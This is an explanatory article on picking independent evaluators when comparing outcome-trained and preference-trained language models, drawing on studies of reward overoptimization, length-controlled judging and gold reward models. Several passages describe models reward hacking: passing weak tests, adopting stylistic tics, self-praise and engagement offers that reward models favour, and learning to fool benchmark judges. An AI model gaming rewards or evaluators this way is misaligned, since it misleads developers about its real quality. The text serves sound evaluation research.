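# Choosing an independent evaluator when comparing outcome-trained and preference-trained language models

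## Two kinds of training reward and what a fair evaluator must do

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then learns to follow instructions from worked examples. It then usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses, receives a score for each, called the reward, and shifts toward the kind of response that scores well. The reward can come from checking the result, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from predicting which response people would prefer. A developer who wants to know which reward produced the better model needs an evaluator to judge both models. The two rewards are poor candidates because each model was trained to raise one of them.

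Both rewards are widely used. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), checks such as answer matching and unit tests are now the standard, while preference rewards remain valuable in open-ended work such as counseling or creative writing, where a program cannot easily verify a response. Many models are trained with both, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes several published recipes. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, received preference training on about a million pairs of responses and then a short run on about 10,000 checkable prompts. DeepSeek R1 was trained at large scale on reasoning problems near the start and with a mix of the two rewards in its last stage. A comparison may therefore involve two versions of one base model that differ in a single stage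 of training. The models or groups of models being compared are called arms, as in clinical trials.

### How each reward trains a model

An outcome reward is a training score based on a check of the result. Training on it is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems together with their checkers, describes the usual loop. The trainer draws a question, the model writes several candidate answers, and a program called the verifier gives each answer 1 if it passes the check and 0 otherwise. An update then makes the model more likely to produce the rewarded answers and less likely to produce the others.

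Suppose a model writes eight answers to the question "What is 17 × 24?" and three of them end in the reference answer, 408. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.375. The common training method that Baldo and colleagues describe weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, so the three correct answers get +0.625 and the five wrong ones get −0.375. These weights depend only on the final answers, so an answer that reaches 408 through two mistakes that cancel gets the same +0.625 as one with a correct derivation.

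*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists such checks in several domains: symbolic or formal verification in mathematics, unit tests in code, proof checking in logic, database lookup for factual questions, and wins and losses in games. It says their main advantage is that they do not rely on a learned, fallible reward model, but that a solution can still pass the check without being correct. This failure may be tolerable in training, but it is more serious in evaluation, because a model that has learned to satisfy weak tests will keep satisfying them when the same tests grade it.

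A preference reward is based on people's choices between responses, and training on it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and suggested checking a current source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

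A reward model learns from many such choices to score responses. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and it is trained to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If the Ramaphosa answer scored 1.5 and the Zuma answer −0.5, d would be 2 and the predicted chance that people prefer the Ramaphosa answer would be about 88%. Adding 100 to both scores would not change that chance, so the scores have no fixed zero. Comparing them with a test pass rate, or with another reward model's scores, requires first putting them on a common scale. Once the reward model is trained, the policy (the language model in training) writes new responses, the reward model scores them,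 and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely, generally with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

The South African example also shows how a reward model can go wrong. The preferred answer is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious than the rejected one, and we can't tell from a single choice which of these qualities the person liked. From thousands of such pairs, a reward model may learn to score answers higher for correctness, length, or a careful closing sentence. If length is easier to produce than correctness, training will make answers longer rather than more accurate.

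Liu and colleagues formalize this by splitting the true usefulness of a response into the learned reward and an error term. The error on the responses that training selects is what matters, and it can be far larger than the average error. If a reward model badly overrated one response in a hundred, its accuracy on ordinary pairs would hardly suffer. But a procedure that draws 100 responses and keeps the top scorer would have at least one overrated response to choose from about 63% of the time. The arithmetic is the same for a test suite that wrongly passes one program in a hundred. With enough training, the reward can keep rising after quality has stopped improving, which researchers call overoptimization.

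### Target quality and the judge that stands in for it

Before choosing a judge, whoever runs the comparison has to state what it should measure, which is called the target quality. For a coding assistant, this might be the share of its patches that a project's maintainers would merge, and for a counseling model, the share of replies that a clinical psychologist would consider safe and appropriate. The target determines what counts as an error. Users' liking for a warm tone is part of the quality if the target is how much they enjoy a reply, but a bias if the target is factual accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that checkable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style. A team that adopts the pass rate as its target is choosing not to count these qualities.

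Nobody can observe target quality directly, so researchers comparing models rely on a gold evaluator, a judge whose verdict they treat as final even though it can be wrong. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealization that imperfect instruments, such as independently written tests or expert review, can only approximate, and asks researchers to state what the independent evaluation in each study measures.

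An evaluator is independent here if it does not share the errors that a model learned to exploit from either training signal. A judge inside the developer's company can meet this condition, and an outside organization can fail it, for instance by grading with a reward model that learned from the same preference data as the reward model used in training.

### Three meanings of "held out"

Researchers call an evaluation "held out" when they have kept something out of training. The term can mean new prompts, a new copy of the evaluator, or an evaluator with different errors, and only the last of these is independent in the sense above.

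New prompts guard against memorization, because a model that has stored the answers to its training questions will do worse on questions it has not seen. However, a habit that the reward encouraged carries over to new prompts. Baldo and colleagues trained a counseling model using a reward model alone and gave it 1,000 conversations from outside the training data. About 60% of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none early in training. Their creative-writing model answered unseen prompts with stories that almost all contained the word "galactic". A reward model that gives such habits high scores on the training prompts will generally do so on new ones. Wahi also says that new inputs scored by the same biased judge can expose memorized cases and still miss a shortcut that works on that judge whatever the input.

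A developer can train a second reward model from a different random seed, or on another portion of the same data, and use it only for grading, but it can still share the first one's errors if both start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much such reward models differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, then trained five reward models from each, again varying the seed, for a total of 25 per task and model size. The 25 were nearly interchangeable on ordinary validation pairs. At the largest of three sizes, their accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences that validation accuracy had not revealed appeared when one reward model picked the best of several responses and the others scored its pick. Reward models from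 the same pretraining run overrated the pick, while those from other pretraining runs gave it significantly lower scores.

Using reward models from different pretraining runs did not remove all their shared errors either. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against five such reward models, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly half for three of the five, and also for the five combined. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in list format. The team also graded its trained models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. The PaLM 2 grades showed more deterioration in the heavily trained models. All of these were small models by present standards, though reward models from different pretraining runs still disagreed at larger sizes.

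Retraining a reward model to correct known exploits also has limits. Baldo and colleagues trained a new reward model on roughly 30,000 original examples plus about 15,000 pairs that penalized the exploits they had found. Test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and the next policy trained against the new model learned mostly different exploits.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) changes both the prompts and the evaluator. The researchers reserved 10% of their prompts for evaluation and tracked progress with a reward model whose training data overlapped only slightly with that of the reward models used in training. They also had Gemini 3 Pro, a general model from Google, compare pairs of responses, judging each pair twice with the order switched. This is sounder than using a reseeded copy, but separate data do not guarantee separate errors, since two groups of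 annotators may both overrate long answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents that model judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how errors coincide on responses the trained model can produce, instead of inferring independence from the names of models or companies.

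The same applies to test suites. Fresh programming problems scored by the same kind of test change only the prompts, and a rewritten suite that omits the same edge cases is just a new copy of the old one. An independent evaluator needs tests whose errors differ from those of the tests used in training.

### Differential bias

A simple model makes the requirement exact. For each arm,

measured score = target quality + evaluator bias on that arm + noise

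Bias here means the evaluator's average error on that arm's responses, and noise is the accident of which prompts and responses the evaluation happened to sample. Subtracting one arm from the other gives

measured gap = true gap + differential bias + noise

Differential bias is the evaluator's average error on one arm minus its average error on the other. An equal error on both arms cancels out and does not affect the comparison.

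Medical statisticians have long worked with this distinction. In *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) start from a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy, where hemoglobin was 6.9 grams per liter higher in the supplement group than in the placebo group. A constant measurement error in both groups would leave that difference unbiased. In their simulations, readings 5% too high in both groups moved the difference only to 7.2, while readings 5% too high in the supplement group alone moved it to 13.3. The second effect is much larger because the 5% applies to the whole hemoglobin level of about 120, which adds about 6 to one group only. Similarly, when the gap between two language models is small relative to their scores, a modest error in one model's score can be larger than the gap.

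Suppose target quality is the percentage of responses that meet a stated standard, and every evaluator scores on that scale. The true values are 60 for the preference-trained model and 62 for the outcome-trained model. The reward model used in training scores the preference-trained model 10 points too high, and the tests used in training score the outcome-trained model 9 points too high. Each scores the other model correctly. A harsh judge scores both models 15 points too low. In the table, each gap or bias is the outcome-trained model's value minus the preference-trained model's.

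| Evaluator | Preference-trained (true 60) | Outcome-trained (true 62) | Differential bias | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from training | 70 | 62 | −10 | −8 |
| Tests from training | 60 | 71 | +9 | +11 |
| Harsh judge | 45 | 47 | 0 | +2 |

The reward model puts the preference-trained model ahead by 8, when the outcome-trained model is actually ahead by 2. The tests put the outcome-trained model ahead by 11, an exaggeration that could matter a great deal to a developer weighing the cost of outcome training. The harsh judge's score for each model is further from the truth than the reward model's score for the preference-trained model or the tests' score for the outcome-trained model, but only the harsh judge gets the gap right. Averaging the reward model and the tests would give a gap of 1.5, which is close only because their biases happen to be nearly equal and opposite,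 and in practice nobody knows the sizes of those biases beforehand.

Using more prompts would not correct the reward model's bias. If each model answered 10,000 prompts of its own, the standard error of the measured gap would be about 0.7 points, and the false 8-point lead would look very secure. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a study of how software teams use automated evaluations, Schultzberg (2026) makes the general point that a larger task set reduces noise but not a judge's bias.

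Real judges usually accept some share of good responses and some share of bad ones, rather than subtracting a flat 15 points. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones from either model. The preference-trained model then scores 0.9 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 62, and the outcome-trained model scores 0.9 × 62 + 0.2 × 38 = 63.4. The outcome-trained model still leads, but the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.4. If the preference-trained model has learned a style that makes the judge accept 30% of its bad responses, its score rises to 66 and it leads by 2.6. Schultzberg states the general result that a judge equally accurate on both arms of a comparison only rescales the gap, while one whose accuracy depends on the arm can reverse the gap's sign.

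In the counseling experiment of Baldo and colleagues, a difference in how leniently two judges scored nearly cancelled out when two models were compared. One model was trained on a reward model alone, while the other's training also penalized exploits as they appeared. The language model GLM 5.2 scored both on an outside benchmark, but its scores were open to suspicion because it had also written the penalties. Late in training, its average scores were 3.39 and 3.84 respectively, a gap of 0.45. Kimi-K3, a model from another developer, scored each model about 0.2 higher, at 3.59 and 4.05, a gap of 0.46. The agreement makes a bias peculiar to GLM 5.2 unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

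A developer who suspects differential bias can estimate it by having a better judge also score a smaller sample, and then subtract it, but still has to find that judge. There are four main candidates. Held-out human raters, who supplied none of the training preferences, score or compare both models' responses. Hidden tests check a program or an answer with tests that the model could not see while it worked and that were never used as its reward. Expert graders, such as the maintainers of a software project or professional mathematicians, judge the work by the standards of their own field. Stronger model judges are language models, more capable than the ones being compared, that follow written grading instructions and can grade far more responses than people can.

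## A controlled comparison of answer-checking and preference rewards

Published outcome-trained and preference-trained models usually differ in more than their reward. They may also have different base models, training prompts and training lengths, any of which could explain a gap between them. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences in *Where and What to Reward?*. Every main run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and used 5,000 prompts, the same optimizer and 15 passes through the data. The main runs differed only in their reward and the source of their prompts.

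The team then evaluated mathematics and science by matching final answers, code by running tests, and open-ended conversation by asking another language model. The preference-trained model did about as well as the outcome-trained model in mathematics and much better in conversation. Each result is less trustworthy if the evaluation method made the same errors as one of the training rewards.

### Four runs and their scores

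The Math-RLVR run trained a model on competition problems from the MATH dataset and rewarded it when its final answer matched the reference. Web-RLVR used the same kind of reward on questions from many subjects, including one about how much work friction does when someone drags a 150-kilogram mass ten meters. Math-RM used the same problems as Math-RLVR, in the same order, but a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family scored the responses. Chat-RM also used a reward model, but its training data consisted of open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of those requests concerned mathematics or statistics.

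In the table, MATH500 is the percentage of 500 competition problems the model answered correctly. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are the two chat benchmarks, both scored by Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model.

| Run | Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-RLVR | Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web-RLVR | Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
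| Math-RM | Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat-RM | Open-ended | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The base model scored 71.6 on MATH500, so all four runs improved on it. Chat-RM finished 0.6 points behind Math-RLVR, a difference of three problems out of 500. On other benchmarks with checkable answers, Chat-RM led by 5.6 points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) but trailed by 2.6 on AIME (problems from an American mathematics competition) and by 4.7 on MBPP (short Python exercises). When the team repeated a different run with a new random seed, most scores moved by up to 2.1 points and GPQA by 4.0, so several of these differences are too small to interpret.

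In conversation, Chat-RM led Math-RLVR by 31.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.2 on Arena-Hard, but the two runs also used different prompts. Math-RM and Math-RLVR differ only in the reward, and the gaps between them are 4.4 and 1.6 points. On the questions from many subjects, replacing the answer check with the reward model raised AlpacaEval 2 by 12.7 points, from 35.1 to 47.8. The reward model's advantage therefore grew as the prompts became more open-ended. No run paired chat prompts with an answer check, because a request for hotel recommendations, for example, has no reference answer to match, so the 31.3-point lead can only be attributed to the reward and prompts together.

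The pattern also appeared with other starting models. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, Chat-RM scored 63.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and Math-RLVR scored 35.6. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, Chat-RM scored 35.1 and Math-RLVR scored 23.3, and their MATH500 scores were again nearly equal.

### How the chat benchmarks work

For each of AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions, the judge compares the tested model's response with a stored response from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and picks the better one. The score is roughly the percentage of instructions on which the judge picks the tested model. Arena-Hard uses 500 demanding prompts, with responses from an older version of GPT-4 as the baseline. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order switched to limit any bias toward the response shown first. A verdict that one response is much better counts three times as much as a narrow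 one.

Both benchmarks are trusted because their results agree with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between responses from two unnamed models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings at $20 per evaluation. This is good evidence that a model judge can rank many public models roughly as voters would. It is weaker evidence that a judge can compare two versions of one small model when one was trained to score well on a reward model, because a judging error that rarely matters among public models could greatly affect that comparison. Voters also have their own tastes, and a judge can agree with them without being accurate about facts.

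Some of these preferences are well documented. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that model judges weighted style more heavily than factuality and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. In the original AlpacaEval, a developer could raise a model's score just by making its responses longer.

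*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the length correction that AlpacaEval 2 now uses. The correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two responses. It then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predictions to estimate how often the judge would prefer the model if both responses were equally long. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

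Length control matters in Yin and colleagues' comparison because response lengths differed greatly between runs. On AlpacaEval 2 prompts, responses averaged 434 to 440 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the two runs with answer checks and 729 for Chat-RM. Without length control, Chat-RM scored 68.8 and Math-RLVR 30.8, a lead of 38.0 points. Length control reduced that lead by about 7 points, to 31.3.

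For Arena-Hard, the team applied a related adjustment called style control, which also accounts for markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang developed the method for Chatbot Arena in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, and it changed the site's ranking. In the reward comparison, it only reduced Chat-RM's lead from 15.2 to 14.2 points, as Chat-RM's score fell from 79.4 to 77.0 and Math-RLVR's from 64.2 to 62.8.

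Neither adjustment removes every effect of style. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single model's length-controlled score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write. That 6-point range could not explain a 31-point lead, but it is larger than the 4.4-point gap between Math-RM and Math-RLVR. Style control also adjusts only for the features it measures. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added controls for emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and the voting site, now called Arena, acknowledges that unobserved factors may remain because the analysis is observational.

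Correcting for length can also remove real differences in quality. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues split a judge's preference into two parts: qualities such as correctness and consistency, which do not depend on length, and the amount of information in the response, which does. If a longer travel plan is more useful because it includes opening hours, holding length constant removes some of that advantage from the comparison.

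### Replacing the judge

Yin and colleagues then had Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, rejudge the responses from Math-RLVR, Web-RLVR and Chat-RM using the same judging instructions, baseline responses and scoring rules. Chat-RM still came first on both benchmarks, but its lead over Math-RLVR shrank by about half or more.

Gemini also gave much lower scores throughout, which makes the shrinkage hard to interpret in percentage points, because win rates near zero have less room to differ. Comparing log-odds accounts for this. The log-odds of a win rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. Under Gemini, Math-RLVR won about once for every 10.2 losses on AlpacaEval 2 and Chat-RM about once for every 3.6. Chat-RM's odds were therefore 2.9 times as high as Math-RLVR's, a gap of 1.05 in log-odds. Under Qwen2, they were 3.7 times as high, a gap of 1.31.

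| Benchmark | Judge | Math-RLVR | Chat-RM | Lead in points | Lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 | 1.31 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.9 | 21.9 | 13.0 | 1.05 |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 64.2 | 79.4 | 15.2 | 0.77 |
| Arena-Hard | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.8 | 40.5 | 7.7 | 0.33 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the lead fell by 58% in points but only 19% in log-odds, so most of the apparent loss came from Gemini's harsher scoring. The rest may be noise, because the team puts the uncertainty of Gemini's scores at about 2 points either way. If Math-RLVR's score were 6.9 instead of 8.9, the log-odds gap would be 1.33, slightly more than under Qwen2.

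On Arena-Hard, by contrast, the lead fell by 49% in points and 57% in log-odds, so harsher scoring does not explain the drop. Even if Gemini had scored Math-RLVR 2 points too high and Chat-RM 2 points too low, the corrected log-odds gap would be only 0.51, well short of 0.77. The log-odds conversions are approximate because AlpacaEval 2 adjusts its win rates for length and Arena-Hard gives extra weight to strong verdicts, but the contrast between the two benchmarks is too large for that to explain.

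The smaller lead on Arena-Hard has at least two possible explanations. Qwen2 may rate some feature of Chat-RM's responses more highly than Gemini does, which would be a differential bias toward Chat-RM. Or Gemini may distinguish between these responses less consistently, which would bring the two models' scores closer together without favoring either. The published scores can't separate these explanations. Having people judge a sample of the pairs on which Qwen2 and Gemini disagreed, without knowing which model wrote which response, would help separate them.

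Switching the judge from Qwen2 to Gemini shows that Chat-RM's first place doesn't depend on a quirk of Qwen2, but it can't detect a preference that both judges share. The switch also left out Math-RM, the only model that differed from Math-RLVR in reward alone. Those two models were 4.4 and 1.6 points apart under Qwen2, so their comparison was the most likely to change with a new judge.

### Which model each judge's errors would favor

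The mathematics benchmarks are not independent of the answer check used in training, because both score only the final answer. If Math-RLVR had learned to reach reference answers by unsound shortcuts, those answers would still count as correct on MATH500. Chat-RM was never trained on this check, so any difference in bias between the two models should favor Math-RLVR.

Any bias in the judge would probably have favored Math-RLVR, yet that model showed almost no advantage. An error shared between training and evaluation is therefore unlikely to explain the near-tie. The finding covers only the share of correct final answers, and a 500-problem test could miss a difference of a point or two.

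An answer check can also wrongly reject good work because its format is unexpected. In this experiment, after one pass through the data, Math-RLVR solved 7.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and Math-RM solved 73.2%. By the fifth pass, Math-RLVR solved 81.1% and Math-RM 79.3%. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. Anyone who stopped after the first pass would have seen a 66-point advantage for Math-RM that had little to do with programming ability.

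A similar problem affected the untrained Qwen3-8B-Base. Many of its programs contained the typed characters for a line break instead of actual line breaks, so Python could not run them. When the team converted these characters to line breaks, the model's MBPP score rose from 9.8 to 43.1, while the scores of the 8B runs with answer checks rose by at most 0.8 points. Without the conversion, training with answer checks would have appeared to improve programming far more than it did.

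The team therefore checked whether formatting affected the MATH500 result. It used a small Qwen model to sort each incorrect response into format errors and reasoning errors, corrected the labels with two fixed rules, and inspected the format errors of several models by hand. Format errors made up 0.6% of all Math-RLVR responses and 0.8% of Chat-RM's, while reasoning errors made up 19.6% and 20.0%. So the answer checker rejected few correct answers from either model because of their format. Because the team sorted only incorrect responses, it did not measure how often each model reached a correct answer by bad reasoning.

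No human rated any of the responses, and on the chat benchmarks the judges are probably biased toward Chat-RM. Chat-RM was trained to raise its score from a reward model, and the Skywork reward models learned from preference data that people and AI systems curated together. The judges, Qwen2 and Gemini, are separate models, but like most assistants they were also trained to produce responses people like. The reward model and both judges could therefore overrate the same confident tone or thorough-looking structure. Yin and colleagues note that their reward models and judges encode the preferences in their training data, and that optimizing against them can amplify social biases.

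Qwen2's possible bias toward its own model family is less of a concern. It might prefer responses that resemble its own, but Math-RLVR and Chat-RM both started from the main base model, a Qwen3 model, so much of that preference should cancel. Qwen2 also ranked Chat-RM first among the runs that started from Llama.

The team concludes that the advantage of reward-model training in conversation is "not an artifact of the judge". The ranking stayed the same when Gemini was the judge, and Chat-RM's leads were several times larger than the uncertainty in Gemini's scores. The ranking also held after controlling for length and style, and the pattern held with other reward models and starting models. These checks make it very unlikely that Qwen2's peculiarities or response length produced the lead. They do not rule out a preference shared by the reward model and both judges, which none of the checks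 would remove. A trained model can also learn to fool Arena-Hard's judge.

Some of Chat-RM's lead is still probably real. Math-RLVR's training included no chat requests and didn't reward clear explanations or useful suggestions, so it would be surprising if Chat-RM had gained no advantage in chat. The scores are better evidence for the ranking than for how large the lead is, since even the two model judges produce different margins on Arena-Hard.

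### Evaluators in two similar studies

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) compared the same two rewards in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, along with a third in which a language model reasons about a response before scoring it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on five mathematics competitions by matching numerical answers. The starting model averaged 35.2%. Training on problems with easily checked answers raised the average to 39.6% with a rule-based checker called math-verify and to 37.3% with a Skywork reward model. Training on problems with answers that are hard to check, such as complicated formulas, raised it to only 35.7% and 36.0% respectively, so the outcome reward lost most of its benefit when its check was unreliable.

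The same weakness would have affected the evaluation, so for physics problems with formulas as answers the team replaced math-verify with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. To justify the choice, it collected human labels for 168 answers on which o3 and math-verify disagreed. The labels matched o3 in 94% of cases and math-verify in 6%. This is strong evidence for trusting o3 over math-verify when they disagree, but it doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy, because the sample left out every answer that both graded the same way, including any that both got wrong.

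To evaluate conversation, Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, two OpenAI models from outside the Qwen family they were training. They compared only reward models and reasoning judges on these benchmarks, so the results don't show how a model trained on answer checks would have fared. The results do show how much length control can matter, since one reward model raised the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 39.2 to 42.6 but the length-controlled score only from 37.5 to 38.0.

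In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) ran an experiment closer to the comparison by Yin and colleagues. They started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained on worked examples, then trained one model on chat prompts with a reward model and another on mathematics problems with an answer check, using the same settings for 120 steps. Among the versions that wrote out their reasoning first, the mathematics-trained model scored 24.7% on MATH500 and the chat-trained model 19.4%. The near-tie that Yin and colleagues found therefore does not hold for every starting model and training recipe. The chat-trained model did much better in conversation, scoring 52.3 against 28.5 on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as judge.

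Bhaskar and colleagues also used WildBench, which grades each response against a manually checked rubric of criteria written for that prompt. They consider it less open to exploitation than a free choice between two responses. The chat-trained model led on WildBench too, by 38.1 to −1.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. A rubric limits how much the judge's own preferences affect the score, so this agreement is stronger evidence than the same result on another free-choice benchmark would have been.

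Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for habits that preference training may have encouraged. In the version that reasoned before answering, the share of responses containing self-praise, such as "a comprehensive response", rose by 22 percentage points during training, and the share ending with an offer meant to keep the user talking rose by 23. Controls for length and markdown do not adjust for either habit. The researchers did not test whether the judges rewarded these habits. A developer could check this for self-praise by deleting it from some responses and having the judges evaluate them again.

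To guard against bias in the model judges, the researchers themselves ranked responses to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the model that reasoned first to an otherwise similar model without reasoning 62% of the time. With 50 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the result is encouraging but compatible with no difference. The ranking also included a larger Llama model but not the model trained on mathematics with an answer check, so no human judgment supports the chat-trained model's 24-point AlpacaEval lead over the mathematics-trained model.

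## Scoring a preference-trained model with a reward model

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and tracking a model's quality over a whole training run takes many of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labeled the preference data used to train smaller reward models, then scored the policies that had been optimized against those smaller models.

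The design made overoptimization measurable, and many later studies adopted it. However, a judge that supplied the preference labels is not neutral when comparing a preference-trained model with an outcome-trained one.

### The gold reward model experiment

The gold model was a six-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following assistant. Gao and colleagues used a policy to generate pairs of responses and labeled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They reserved 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

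They optimized against each proxy both with ordinary reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but raising n increases the optimization pressure on the proxy, much as longer training does.

The team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, to measure how far each method had moved from the initial policy. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the initial one, averaged over responses from the new policy. If the new policy is four times as likely as the initial one to write each response it produces, the KL distance is ln 4, or about 1.4. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes it as a measure of how much optimization has taken place.

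For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the distance as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues later proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that this formula gives an upper bound on the distance. For example, a model that always wrote the same answer would have a distance of zero for any n.

Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, the team found that two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

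best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The initial policy scores zero. In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which the gold score first rises, and β determines how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. Both depend on the proxy. The team chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well.

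The table shows one best-of-n curve with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The proxy score is set to 1.2d because proxy scores in the experiment rose roughly in proportion to d.

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL distance | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
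| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Picking from 60,000 responses gives about the same gold score as picking from four, although the proxy score is about four times as high.

Reinforcement learning produced the same rise and fall, but over a much larger KL distance. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL distance to compare how much different methods have optimized a policy. Some changes to a policy increase KL distance without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal. The warning also applies when comparing reward sources, because stopping an outcome-trained and a preference-trained model at the same KL distance would not ensure that both had been optimized to the same degree.

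### What changes the curve

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peak gold scores and a slower decline after the peak. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at nearly the same KL distance.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

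Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with newer models and proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. Under this formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 90% as much as going from 3,000 to 30,000, so each further gain of similar size requires about ten times the data. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

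RLHF's usual penalty on KL distance may not prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that a penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given distance without measurably improving the gold score. Its effect on gold scores was the same as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why training selects the reward model's overestimates

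Suppose a proxy's score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Among responses with a given proxy score,

expected gold score = proxy score × V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of the gold score and E is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is error, even though the error averages zero across all responses.

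Under this model, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a second process, in which optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

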